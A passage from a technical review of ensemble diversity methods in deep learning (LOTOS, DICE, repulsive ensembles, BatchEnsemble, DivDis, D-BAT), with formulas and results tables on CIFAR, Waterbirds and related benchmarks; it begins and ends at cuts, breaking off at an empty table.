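$$\max\big(0, \|f(v')\| - \tau\big) + \max\big(0, \|g(v)\| - \tau\big)$$

Suppose both layers keep $x_1$ unchanged and shrink $x_2$ to a fifth. Both are then most sensitive along $x_1$, and each maps a unit vector in that direction to an output of length 1. With $\tau = 0.8$, each output exceeds the threshold by 0.2, so the total penalty is 0.4. If the second layer instead shrinks $x_1$ to a fifth and keeps $x_2$ unchanged, each layer shrinks the other's most sensitive direction to length 0.2, and the penalty is zero. A lower threshold reduces transfer further but makes the members less accurate and less robust individually, so most experiments use 0.8.

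A layer has many sensitive directions, and the general method can compare several of them. For convolutional layers, which apply one small filter across the whole image, the paper argues that comparing one direction is enough. It proves that separating the top directions of two such layers also limits the response to the next ones. The theorem covers layers with a single input and output channel, and the limit loosens quickly with each further direction. For a three-by-three filter of length 1 on a 32-by-32 image, it exceeds the clipped layer's maximum response of 1 from the fifth direction on. The experiment is more convincing than the theorem. Comparing 15 directions instead of one lowered transfer by less than a percentage point, and comparing 20 made training worse. Replacing the singular vectors with random directions hardly improved on clipping.

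Applying LOTOS only to the first layer also reduced transfer, so it can be used on members of different designs, whose first layers all receive the same image. LOTOS adds little training time once the networks are clipped. One pass through the data took 33 seconds for three ordinary ResNet-18 networks, 75 with clipping, and 79 with both clipping and LOTOS.

### What LOTOS gains and what it costs

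The main tests used black-box attacks from separately trained substitutes, with 50 steps of projected gradient descent and changes of up to 0.04 per pixel. The researchers report robust accuracy as one minus the transferability rate. They therefore count only attacks that had fooled the substitute, and their figures are not directly comparable with accuracy over all attacked images. These are the results for ResNet-18 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10:

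| Training | One network | Three members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Clipping | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| LOTOS | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Clipping made each network more robust, but an ensemble of nine clipped networks was only 1.3 points more accurate than a single one. With LOTOS, increasing the ensemble from three members to nine added 12.9 points. This larger gain is the clearest evidence that the LOTOS members differ in a way that helps the ensemble resist attacks.

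The advantage was much smaller with batch normalisation, which partly undoes the clipping. Three such ResNet-18 networks had a robust accuracy of 30.3% with ordinary training, 35.2% with clipping and 36.3% with LOTOS, so most of the improvement came from clipping. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.3% to 94.7% with clipping and 94.6% with LOTOS. With adversarial training added, robust accuracy was 60.1% without clipping, 60.9% with clipping and 61.7% with LOTOS.

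White-box attacks on the networks without batch normalisation showed a similar pattern. Under projected gradient descent, accuracy was 21.5% for the ordinary ensemble, 37.4% with clipping and 39.9% with LOTOS. Low transfer between pairs helps less here because an attacker who can see every member can search for an input change that fools them all.

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues also combined LOTOS with TRS, and this combination lost more accuracy on unaltered images. The table includes DLA, another design for image classifiers.

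| Network and dataset | Unaltered images, TRS | Unaltered images, TRS and LOTOS | Black-box attack, TRS | Black-box attack, TRS and LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 92.7% | 30.8% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 67.2% | 12.3% | 20.7% |
| DLA, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 93.2% | 31.2% | 35.3% |
| DLA, CIFAR-100 | 72.6% | 66.8% | 23.2% | 24.3% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the combination gained 10.7 points of accuracy under attack and lost 1.7 on unaltered images. Clipping alone accounted for 5.1 points of the gain. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 gained 8.4 points under attack and lost 6.1 on unaltered images. DLA gained 1.1 points under attack on CIFAR-100, which is less than the variation between training runs, and lost 5.8 on unaltered images.

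## Diversity in features and in weights

LOTOS makes corresponding layers of different members respond to different input directions. Other methods diversify the layers' features or weights. Members that base their predictions on different features should make different mistakes, but encouraging this requires measuring how much two members' features have in common.

### Why distance between features misleads

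Two members' features can be far apart and still contain the same information. Reordering a network's units can cause this, as can several other changes. In the table, one member has features (3, 4) for an image and output $2h_1 + h_2$. The other member has the same features after a simple change, which its last layer reverses.

| Change | Features | Last layer | Output | Distance from (3, 4) | Cosine with (3, 4) |
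|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | $2h_1 + h_2$ | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Reorder | (4, 3) | $h_1 + 2h_2$ | 10 | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| Add 10 | (13, 14) | $2h_1 + h_2 - 30$ | 10 | 14.1 | 0.99 |
| Rotate by 90° | (−4, 3) | $-h_1 + 2h_2$ | 10 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Flip the signs | (−3, −4) | $-2h_1 - h_2$ | 10 | 10 | −1 |

A second member can add constants to its features or rotate them and still give the same output as the first for every image, so the two make the same mistakes. Yet if training rewards distance between features, the member can increase that reward without limit by adding ever larger constants. If features are compared by cosine instead, a rotation can make identical information look unrelated. Rame and Cord blame this kind of symmetry for the loss of accuracy when they rewarded such distances.

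### Mutual information and the class

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and reversible changes to either variable don't affect it. For two ensemble members with features $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, the mutual information $I(Z_1; Z_2)$ is the sum of the features' entropies minus their joint entropy.

Training members to reduce this to zero would be a mistake, because they all have to predict the same class and good features must share information about it. Suppose a set of photographs shows cats or dogs, indoors or outdoors, in colour or in black and white, and all eight combinations are equally common. Each of the three facts then carries one bit of information. The first member's features record the animal and the place, and the second member has three options:

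| Second member's features record | $I(Z_1; Z_2)$ | $I(Z_1; Z_2 \mid Y)$ | Can it tell cats from dogs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and place | 2 bits | 1 bit | Yes |
| Animal and colour | 1 bit | 0 bits | Yes |
| Colour only | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |

In the middle row, each member's features carry 2 bits and the two together carry 3, so they share 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit, which is the class itself. The conditional mutual information $I(Z_1; Z_2 \mid Y)$, which Rame and Cord call the conditional redundancy, measures what the features still share once the class $Y$ is known. Among cats alone, each member has 1 bit left and the two together have 2, so they share nothing. The conditional redundancy is zero when the features share only the class, whereas a penalty on the unconditional $I(Z_1; Z_2)$ would favour the useless member in the last row.

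In a variation that connects conditional redundancy to errors, each member has a single feature, its guess about which of two equally common classes an image belongs to. The guess is wrong for 10% of the images in each class.

| Errors of the two members | Both wrong | $I(Z_1; Z_2)$ | $I(Z_1; Z_2 \mid Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the same images | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Independent | 1% | 0.32 bits | 0 bits |
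| Never on the same images | 0% | 0.28 bits | 0.02 bits |

Conditional redundancy is lowest when the members' errors are independent. Errors that never coincide would be better for the ensemble, but they are dependent, so their redundancy is slightly higher. A penalty on conditional redundancy therefore encourages only independent errors, while negative correlation learning encourages negatively correlated ones.

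### How DICE trains its members

For two members and an image $X$, DICE minimises

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big[I(X;Z_1 \mid Y) + I(X;Z_2 \mid Y)\big] - \big[I(Y;Z_1) + I(Y;Z_2)\big] + \delta\, I(Z_1;Z_2 \mid Y)$$

The subtracted bracket rewards features for containing information about the class, and the first bracket penalises whatever else they retain from the image. Together they form a version of the information bottleneck, an older idea of training a network to discard what its task does not require. The final term penalises the conditional redundancy. In the photograph example, each member is penalised for one bit of irrelevant information (the place or the colour), and the pair is penalised for another bit if both record the place. Two members cannot share more irrelevant information than either of them has, so the first bracket alone also limits the redundancy, but less directly.

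Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real network, so DICE approximates them. For the bottleneck, each member outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every feature, and training draws the feature's value at random from that distribution. Each class has a learned centre $b$ for every feature, and the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu - b)^2 + \sigma^2 - \log \sigma^2 - 1\big]$$

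This term is zero when the mean sits at the class's centre and the variance is 1, so it pulls images of the same class together. The ordinary information bottleneck has one centre for all images, so it also pulls different classes together. The usual cross-entropy, calculated on the sampled features, keeps the classes apart. After training, the ensemble uses only the means.

To estimate the redundancy, DICE trains another small network, the discriminator. It receives a class and two lists of features, one from each member. The lists come either from the same image or from two different images of that class, and the discriminator outputs a probability $w$ that they come from the same image. If training uses equal numbers of same-image and different-image pairs, the ratio $w/(1-w)$ estimates how many times more common a given pair of lists is among same-image pairs than among different-image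 pairs. The average logarithm of this ratio over same-image pairs estimates the conditional redundancy.

The photographs show why this works. Suppose both members record the animal and the place. Two lists from one photograph always match on the place, while lists from two different cat photographs match half the time. Matches are therefore twice as common among same-image pairs, so the best discriminator outputs 2/3 for a matching pair. The logarithm of this 2:1 ratio is 1 bit, which is the correct redundancy. If the second member records the colour instead of the place, its list doesn't help the discriminator tell whether the pair came from one photograph, so the best output is 1/2 and the estimate is zero.

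The members train to lower this estimate, while the discriminator trains to tell the pairs apart, taking four steps for each step the members take. Researchers also call this adversarial training, although it involves no adversarial examples. The full formula for the estimate has a second term, which Rame and Cord dropped because it rewards members for creating false links between different images. Keeping it lowered accuracy slightly, from 77.51% to 77.40%.

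With more than two members, DICE adds up the redundancy over all pairs, which can miss information that appears only when three members are considered together. Suppose that, within a class, the first two members' features are independent random bits, and the third member's feature records whether those bits match. No two of the features share any information, yet any two determine the third. Rame and Cord leave such interactions out because the number of interactions grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

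### What DICE gained in 2021

The main tests used ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100. Some ensembles consisted of separate networks, while in others the members saved computation by sharing their lower layers and branching only near the end.

| Training | Four members with shared lower layers | Four separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.78% | 77.38% |
| Compression only | 76.98% | 77.64% |
| Compression and unconditional redundancy | 77.30% | – |
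| DICE | 77.51% | 77.92% |

With separate networks, DICE improved on independent training by 0.54 points, and compression alone accounted for about half of that gain. With shared layers, compression accounted for just over a quarter of the 0.73-point gain. The theoretical argument for DICE rests mainly on conditioning on the class, but this added 0.21 points to the unconditional version, only slightly more than the variation between training runs.

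The benefit grew with ensemble size, from 0.31 points for two separate networks to 0.59 for five and 0.76 for ten. Five DICE networks reached 78.41%, about the same as seven independent ones (78.36%), so DICE can save computation at prediction time, but it makes training more complicated. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. Accuracy rose from 94.75% to 95.01% with four ResNet-32 members and from 95.62% to 95.74% with three ResNet-110 members. In the ResNet-110 test, compression alone lowered accuracy to 94.65%.

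A stronger redundancy penalty made the members more diverse in their errors but less accurate individually, so its strength needs tuning. Rame and Cord chose it on held-out images, and the best value rose from 0.1 for two members to 0.25 for six. With four members that shared lower layers, DICE reduced the calibration error from 7.5% to 4.1%, but after rescaling the logits, independent training had a lower error (1.6%) than DICE (2.6%).

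The discriminator was also useful after training. Rame and Cord expected unfamiliar images to produce more redundant features, so they lowered the ensemble's confidence wherever the discriminator's output was high. This raised the AUC for separating CIFAR-100 images and crops of another image collection from 0.747 to 0.772, compared with 0.724 for independent training.

DIBS (Sinha et al., 2020) is close to the unconditional version of DICE. Its members share lower layers, and its bottleneck pulls the features of every class towards the same centre. Its diversity term estimates a Jensen–Shannon divergence between features from same-image pairs and features from unrelated pairs. It also compares features from within one member and from the common centre. Rame and Cord report that these additions lowered performance in their experiments, but they give no figures. DIBS had no published CIFAR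 results or code for them to compare with.

### Repulsion between weights and between outputs

Repulsive ensembles come from Bayesian statistics, which treats the weights as uncertain. The training data make some settings of the weights more probable than others, and the ideal prediction averages over all of them in proportion to their probability, called the posterior. A repulsive ensemble approximates this with a small number of members that move towards probable weights while pushing one another apart. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add such a push to the training of a deep ensemble. A common form of the update moves the weights $w_i$ of member $i$ along

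$$\nabla_{w_i} \log p(w_i \mid \text{data}) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)}, \qquad k(w_i, w_j) = e^{-\|w_i - w_j\|^2 / h}$$

The first term improves the fit to the data. The second pushes members away from crowded regions, and $h$ sets its range. For two members with one weight each and $h = 1$, the push is 0.54 at a distance of 1, 0.07 at a distance of 2, and almost zero at a distance of 4.

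Ensemble members with different weights can still behave the same way, because a large network can represent the same function with many different sets of weights. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022), a set of lecture notes, therefore recommends repelling the members' outputs from one another rather than their weights. No method can compare outputs for every possible input, so training compares them on the current batch of examples. *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2024) uses this approach to predict a physical quantity, and *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes it for separating real astronomical detections from false ones.

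Ensemble members have less freedom to produce different outputs in image classification, because most training images have one clearly correct class. Pushing the members' logits apart can therefore prevent them from fitting the data. Yashima, Suzuki and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*, offer this as a possible explanation for why ensembles that repel outputs fit poorly. Abe and colleagues give a similar explanation for why rewarding different predictions harms large classifiers.

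### Repulsion between features

Yashima and colleagues apply the repulsion to features, so members can agree on easy images while using different features to reach their answers. A lion, for example, is recognisable by its mane or by its face. A member that relies on the face could still recognise a lioness, which has no mane.

Distances between members' features normally mean little, because each member's last layer can undo a reordering or rotation of its features. Here all members share one last layer, so such a change would alter the output. Some differences still have no effect. For example, if the last layer gives two features identical weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes no logit. The method therefore finds the few directions in which the features most affect the loss, and repels members only along those.

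Yashima and colleagues tested ensembles of ten Wide ResNet-16-4 networks. The last column gives accuracy on corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.4% | 77.4% | 46.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 96.4% | 82.3% | 52.9% |
| Repelling weights | 96.4% | 82.3% | 52.8% |
| Repelling outputs | 96.1% | 79.0% | 49.5% |
| Repelling features | 96.5% | 82.9% | 53.5% |

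Repelling weights made almost no difference, and repelling outputs lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than three points. Repelling features raised accuracy by 0.6 points on both versions of CIFAR-100. This is small compared with the 4.9 points that an ordinary deep ensemble gained over a single network, but it added only one second to each 16-second pass through the data. On ImageNet, five ResNet-50 networks reached 78.0% accuracy with or without feature repulsion. On corrupted ImageNet images, feature repulsion raised accuracy from 40.9% to 42.4%, though in a single training run.

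The gain in accuracy may not come entirely from the repulsion, because the method also needs a prior, an assumption made before training about which feature values are plausible. CIFAR-100 accuracy was 82.9% with the best prior, but 82.1% with a uniform prior, which has no effect on training. The latter is slightly below the deep ensemble. Heat maps of which parts of an image a network uses give better evidence that the members came to differ. These maps overlapped less than in a deep ensemble on every dataset, and the difference was larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

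The method also seems to need enough features to choose from. The gain on CIFAR-100 was 0.2 points for networks half as wide and 0.5 points for networks twice as wide. With four ResNet-32 networks, which have only 64 features for 100 classes, the method reached 77.6%, below the 77.9% published for DICE. With three somewhat wider networks, the two methods tied at 80.6%.

### Members that share most of their weights

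Separate networks are expensive to store and run, so some designs share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, keeps one weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives each member two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each member rescales whole rows and columns of the shared matrix. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 266,240, which is 1.6% more than a single network needs.

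Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, tested whether BatchEnsemble members behave differently from one another. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured disagreement between members using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Model | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, corrupted images | Disagreement, CIFAR-10 | Disagreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
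| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.037 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.002 | 0.008 |

BatchEnsemble's members disagreed with each other roughly one-twentieth as much as the deep ensemble's members did, and together they were no more accurate than one network. In a simpler test on MNIST digits, four members gave nearly identical predictions, even on unfamiliar images, and the cosine similarities between their weights were close to 1.

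Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings that separate networks can. This is weak evidence for a lack of diversity, because the same is true of members that share their lower layers, and Rame and Cord's four such members were 5.5 points more accurate than a single network even without a diversity term. Training may matter more, since Wen and colleagues reported better results for BatchEnsemble with wider networks and 250 to 375 passes through the data, compared with 75 here, but they did not measure disagreement.

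Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoMETab*, give the members more freedom and control how far apart they start. Their method is for tables of data, such as customer records, and computes each member's weights as

$$W_k = W \circ (\mathbf{1} + A_k B_k^\top)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a matrix of ones, and $A_k$ and $B_k$ have $r$ columns each. If $A_k B_k^\top$ is close to zero, the member is close to the common network. The number of columns, called the rank, limits how complicated the changes can be. With a rank of at least 2, LoMETab can represent every BatchEnsemble and also others. For example, it can double two diagonal entries of $W$ and leave the rest alone, which no rescaling of whole rows and columns can do.

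The other control is the spread of the random numbers used to initialize $A_k$ and $B_k$. At a spread of 0.1, two members chose different classes on at most about 1% of test examples, whatever the rank. With larger spreads, they differed on 5–6% of examples in an income dataset and 14–17% in a particle-collision dataset. Rank mattered only once the spread was large enough. At a spread of 1, raising the rank from 1 to 16 increased the pairwise KL divergence about fourfold on the income data and tenfold on the particle data. BatchEnsemble's near-identical members may therefore have started too close together, though neither group tested this on the other's tasks.

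More disagreement did not reliably improve predictions. Choi and colleagues compared 16 LoMETab members with 32 members of TabM, a version of BatchEnsemble for tabular data. LoMETab did better on five of nine datasets and worse on four, even with the advantage of using the best of five ranks for each dataset. Its largest gain, 2.6% on a forest-cover dataset, came at rank 1, the lowest available.

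### Two tests of feature penalties in 2026

Two studies from 2026 penalised similar features directly, without estimating mutual information. Abdullayev, Devanne and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles*, classified sequences of measurements from 128 datasets. They first tried to make the members' filters, which are weights, perpendicular. The filters changed as intended, but the features stayed similar, so they moved the penalty to the features. Their method trains members one after another and penalises the size of the cosines between a new member's features and those of every earlier member:

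$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{CE}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne j}\big|\cos(F^{\text{new}}_i, F^{\text{old}}_j)\big|$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy. Because of the absolute value, flipping a feature's sign does not change the penalty. But the published sum leaves out pairs with the same index, so if a network's features were perpendicular to one another, an exact copy of it would incur no penalty.

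Four members trained with the penalty were significantly more accurate than four ordinary members. Neither three nor four of them differed significantly from five ordinary members, but with only two members the penalty helped little. Finding no significant difference does not prove that the ensembles are equally good, although the same tests did find four ordinary members significantly worse than five. The benefit of adding members may run out quickly, since on the one dataset whose filters the researchers plotted, the fifth member's filters resembled the second's.

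Abdullayev and colleagues measured diversity by the Fréchet inception distance between two members' features. The distance was higher with the penalty on 90 datasets and lower on 32. But it compares the averages and spreads of features, so it also changes when a network merely reorders its features or adds a constant to them. The improved accuracy is stronger evidence that the members differed usefully.

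The penalty was less successful in Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*. Each of the ensemble's five members has an encoder that condenses a patient's history into 64 features, which another network uses to forecast the next five years. The researchers wanted members to disagree about kinds of patient that were rare in the training data, as a warning that the forecast might be unreliable. They compared four ways of training and used a cosine-based measure to see how much each increased the diversity of the encoders' features.

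| Training | Gain in encoder diversity |
|---|---|
| Different random seeds only | 0.042 |
| Penalty on similar features | 0.041 |
| Random masking of inputs during training | 0.035 |
| A different random resample of the patients for each member | 0.082 |

The penalty did no better than different seeds, while resampling the patients nearly doubled the gain. Hariharan and colleagues suggest that varying the data works better than a penalty that competes with the forecasting loss. The average cosine between the resampled encoders' features was −0.041, which is too close to zero to support their claim that the encoders "actively diverge". Separately trained encoders have no common order for their features, and two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.12.

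In the forecasts themselves, resampling made disagreement between members a larger share of the total uncertainty for two of the three health measures, which gives it some support. But the study does not compare how accurate the forecasts were under the four methods. Resampling can also make an ensemble worse, as it did in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments.

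## Giving members different cues and different weaknesses

Resampling and feature penalties make ensemble members differ, but they don't determine how the members differ. This matters most when the training data fit more than one explanation. Suppose every waterbird in the training photographs has water behind it and every landbird has land. A network can classify all of the photographs correctly using either cue, the bird or the background. If every member uses the background, they will all misclassify a duck in a field.

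### Why separate networks choose the same cue

Waterbirds is a standard image set of birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) made the task harder by removing the other 5%, then tested on all four combinations of bird and background. They report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination a model handles worst. An ordinary network scored 7.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it evidently relied on the background most of the time. In a separate comparison, an ensemble of two independent networks scored 34.8%.

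Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) study this preference for the easiest cue, known as simplicity bias, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary between the classes needs to make the best use of it. In their main image test, each picture has a handwritten digit on top and a CIFAR-10 vehicle below. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck. Four network designs reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the vehicles between images had no effect on their predictions, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The vehicles alone would have been nearly enough, since one of the designs reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles.

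The preference can persist even when the simple cue is less accurate. On synthetic data with one simple cue that was right 95% of the time and several complex ones that were always right, small networks used only the simple cue and made errors about 5% of the time. Ensembles of independent networks did little better on such datasets, because averaging reduced the bias somewhat but the ensembles still ignored every complex cue. Members that rely on the same cue are also vulnerable to the same changes in it. For one network trained on the digits and vehicles, Shah and colleagues computed a single small change that would fool it on many images, and 99.3% of that change fell on the digits.

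It is less certain how far this carries over to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the demonstrations of extreme bias use partly artificial images, because features are hard to define in natural ones. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

### Disagreement on unlabelled images

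Two methods from 2022 use a second, unlabelled set of images in which the cues no longer indicate the same label. Members must fit the labelled images but make different predictions on the unlabelled ones. They can therefore be confident and correct on the labelled training data, where rewarding different predictions greatly harmed large networks.

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses one network with several final layers, called heads, each of which acts as a member. It minimises

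$$\sum_i \ell(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(\hat y_i; \hat y_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is the heads' cross-entropy on the labelled images. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images. The third keeps each head's mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so a head cannot put every unlabelled image in the same class.

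Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another and call the method D-BAT, for "diversity-by-disagreement training". The first network trains normally. With two classes, the second adds this penalty, averaged over the unlabelled images, to its loss on the labelled ones:

$$-\alpha \log\big[p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big]$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities the two members give the same class, and the expression in brackets is the chance that labels drawn from their two predictions would differ. If the first member gives a class 0.9, the penalty (with $\alpha = 1$) is 1.71 when the second also gives it 0.9, and 0.20 when the second gives it 0.1. With more classes, the method treats one member's top class as the first class and combines the rest into the second. Training both members at once was unstable and tended to lose the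 simplest rule, which may be the right one.

The argument for D-BAT rests on a worst case. Assume that at least one rule is right on both the training images and the new ones. This rule is among those that fit the training data, so the first member's error on the new images cannot exceed its largest disagreement with any rule that fits the training data:

$$\text{error}(h_1) \;\le\; \max_{h \text{ fits the training data}} \text{disagreement}(h_1, h)$$

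The second member is an attempt to find the rule that reaches this maximum. If the first member is badly wrong, the second should be closer to the truth.

DivDis and D-BAT can favour different rules. If the first member of a bird ensemble uses the background, the second could use any of the four rules in the table, all of which fit the training images. The table compares each rule with the first member's on unlabelled images that contain either all four combinations of bird and background equally often or only the two mismatched ones.

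| Second member answers "waterbird" if it sees | Disagreement, all combinations | Mutual information, all combinations | Disagreement, mismatched only | Mutual information, mismatched only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0% | 1 bit | 0% | 1 bit |
| A waterbird | 50% | 0 bits | 100% | 1 bit |
| Either | 25% | 0.31 bits | 50% | 0 bits |
| Both | 25% | 0.31 bits | 50% | 0 bits |

When all four combinations occur, the member that classifies by the bird scores best on both measures. When only mismatched images occur, that member always gives the opposite answer to the first, which maximises disagreement. It also maximises mutual information, because each member's answer determines the other's, so DivDis would instead select one of the last two rules. Its third term discourages those rules because they put all mismatched images in one class, but a head could satisfy that term as well by sorting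 the images by some irrelevant detail.

Lee and colleagues minimise mutual information because a member that always contradicts another may be using the same features with the answers reversed. Pagliardini and colleagues, who maximise disagreement, reply with a two-dimensional example in which the unlabelled points are all mismatched. In that example, minimising mutual information produced a diagonal boundary, while maximising disagreement produced the correct vertical one. This objection is weaker for the Waterbirds test, where the unlabelled images include all four combinations.

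### Choosing a member

DivDis ends by keeping a single head. It ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree, asks a person to label the top few (usually 16), and keeps the head that gets most of them right. For the digits and vehicles, one such label was enough, whereas images chosen at random required up to 32. A formula in the paper gives a number of random labels that is always sufficient to find the best of $N$ heads with probability $1 - \delta$:

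$$m = \frac{2\,(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next. If two heads differ by 50 percentage points, choosing the better one with 95% certainty requires 36 labels. A person can also choose without new labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions each head uses.

With D-BAT, users can choose a member in a similar way or average all the members' predictions. If one member gives a duck in a field a 95% probability of being a waterbird and the other gives 5%, the average is 50%. That average doesn't classify the image, but the low confidence is a useful warning. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this by training four members on five CIFAR-10 classes and making them disagree on the other five. On unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, most of the D-BAT ensemble's confidences were below 0.7, while a deep ensemble's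 often exceeded 0.9. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2% for D-BAT and 92% for the deep ensemble.

### What disagreement gained

The next table gives the accuracy of the better of two D-BAT members, chosen using labelled validation images. In the first two rows, a digit and a second picture always agree during training, but only the second picture determines the right answer in the test. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and some of the images show tumours.

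| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digits and vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds (95% match) | 86.0% | 88.7% | – |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The gains were largest where the cues always agreed. They were small for Waterbirds and at most 0.7 points for Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in several visual styles. Averaging both members was usually a little worse than using the better one. On Camelyon17, for example, the average reached 91.9%.

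DivDis scored 82.4% worst-group accuracy on the strict version of Waterbirds. Using the same kind of labels to choose between two independent networks gave only 36.0%, so the improvement came from training the heads to differ and not from the extra labels. DivDis also raised worst-group accuracy from 22.8% to 71.5% on a text task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" always signalled a contradiction during training.

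Lee and colleagues used photographs of celebrities to build four tasks in which two attributes always agreed. DivDis did best on three of them. The fourth task was to recognise wavy hair when it always came with high cheekbones, and DivDis scored 67.1% while an ordinary network scored 71.9%. Perhaps the ordinary network already relied mostly on the hair. Methods that give more weight to exceptions can also do better than DivDis where exceptions exist. One such method reached 81.1% on the usual version of the celebrity task when the researchers tuned it with labels for each group, compared with 55.0% for DivDis. The same method reached 40.6% without those labels.

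### When the unlabelled images do not separate the cues

Both methods assume that the unlabelled images contain mismatches. If every unlabelled waterbird is on water too, the bird rule and the background rule give the same answers on all of them. The second member can then disagree with the first only arbitrarily, by misclassifying unlabelled images. It can do this without hurting its training accuracy if it can tell them apart from the labelled ones, for example because they were taken with a different camera.

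A few mismatches may not be enough either. If they make up 10% of the unlabelled images, the two rules still share 0.53 bits of information. A head that recognised the unlabelled images and split them by brightness could reduce the shared information to zero, so DivDis would reward it more than a head that learned about birds. The theorem that supports D-BAT shows that the second member switches to the other cue, but it avoids this problem by assuming that there are exactly two cues and that the unlabelled data consist only of mismatches.

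Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if telling unlabelled from labelled images is easier than learning another cue. They found that large networks learn to separate the two sets more readily and therefore need a weaker penalty. The best penalty weight $\alpha$ ranged from 1 for small networks to one millionth for the ResNet-50 on Camelyon17. A weak penalty was also better when the unlabelled images resembled the training images, because if the first member classifies them correctly, disagreeing with it cannot make the second more accurate.

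The digits-and-vehicles results show how much the choice of unlabelled images matters. D-BAT gained 23 points when these images combined digits with cars and trucks, but only 8 when they combined digits with frogs, cats and other CIFAR-10 classes. A member cannot learn to tell cars from trucks using images of frogs, and it can disagree with other members about frogs for reasons unrelated to vehicles.

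People who already know about a misleading cue can choose images that help a network avoid relying on it. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in place to treat it, so a network could recognise the drain instead of the disease. For DivDis, Lee and colleagues selected unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain. The AUC on patients without a drain rose from 0.717 to 0.737, a small gain that required knowing about the drains in advance.

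### Perpendicular gradients at the training images

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, do without unlabelled images. They train a set of similar models and penalise the alignment of their gradients at the training images. Pagliardini and colleagues give the penalty for two members as

$$\nabla_h\, g_1^*(x) \cdot \nabla_h\, g_2^*(x)$$

where $g^*$ is a member's highest score and $h$ is either the image itself or the output of a shared encoder. The idea resembles that of Ross and colleagues, but a dot product, unlike their squared cosine, also falls when the gradients get shorter.

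All three methods are meant to produce members that use different features, but none compares features directly. DivDis and D-BAT compare predictions on unlabelled images, and Teney and colleagues compare gradients. Teney and colleagues' method leaves the choice of a member to a separate step, which needs other information about which cue is right. In their tests, they report the best member, which they picked using the correct answers.

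One of these tests uses collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 picture. In training, each image alone predicts the label perfectly. The table, from Lee and colleagues, gives the best member's accuracy when only one of the four images determines the label, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
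|---|---|---|---|---|
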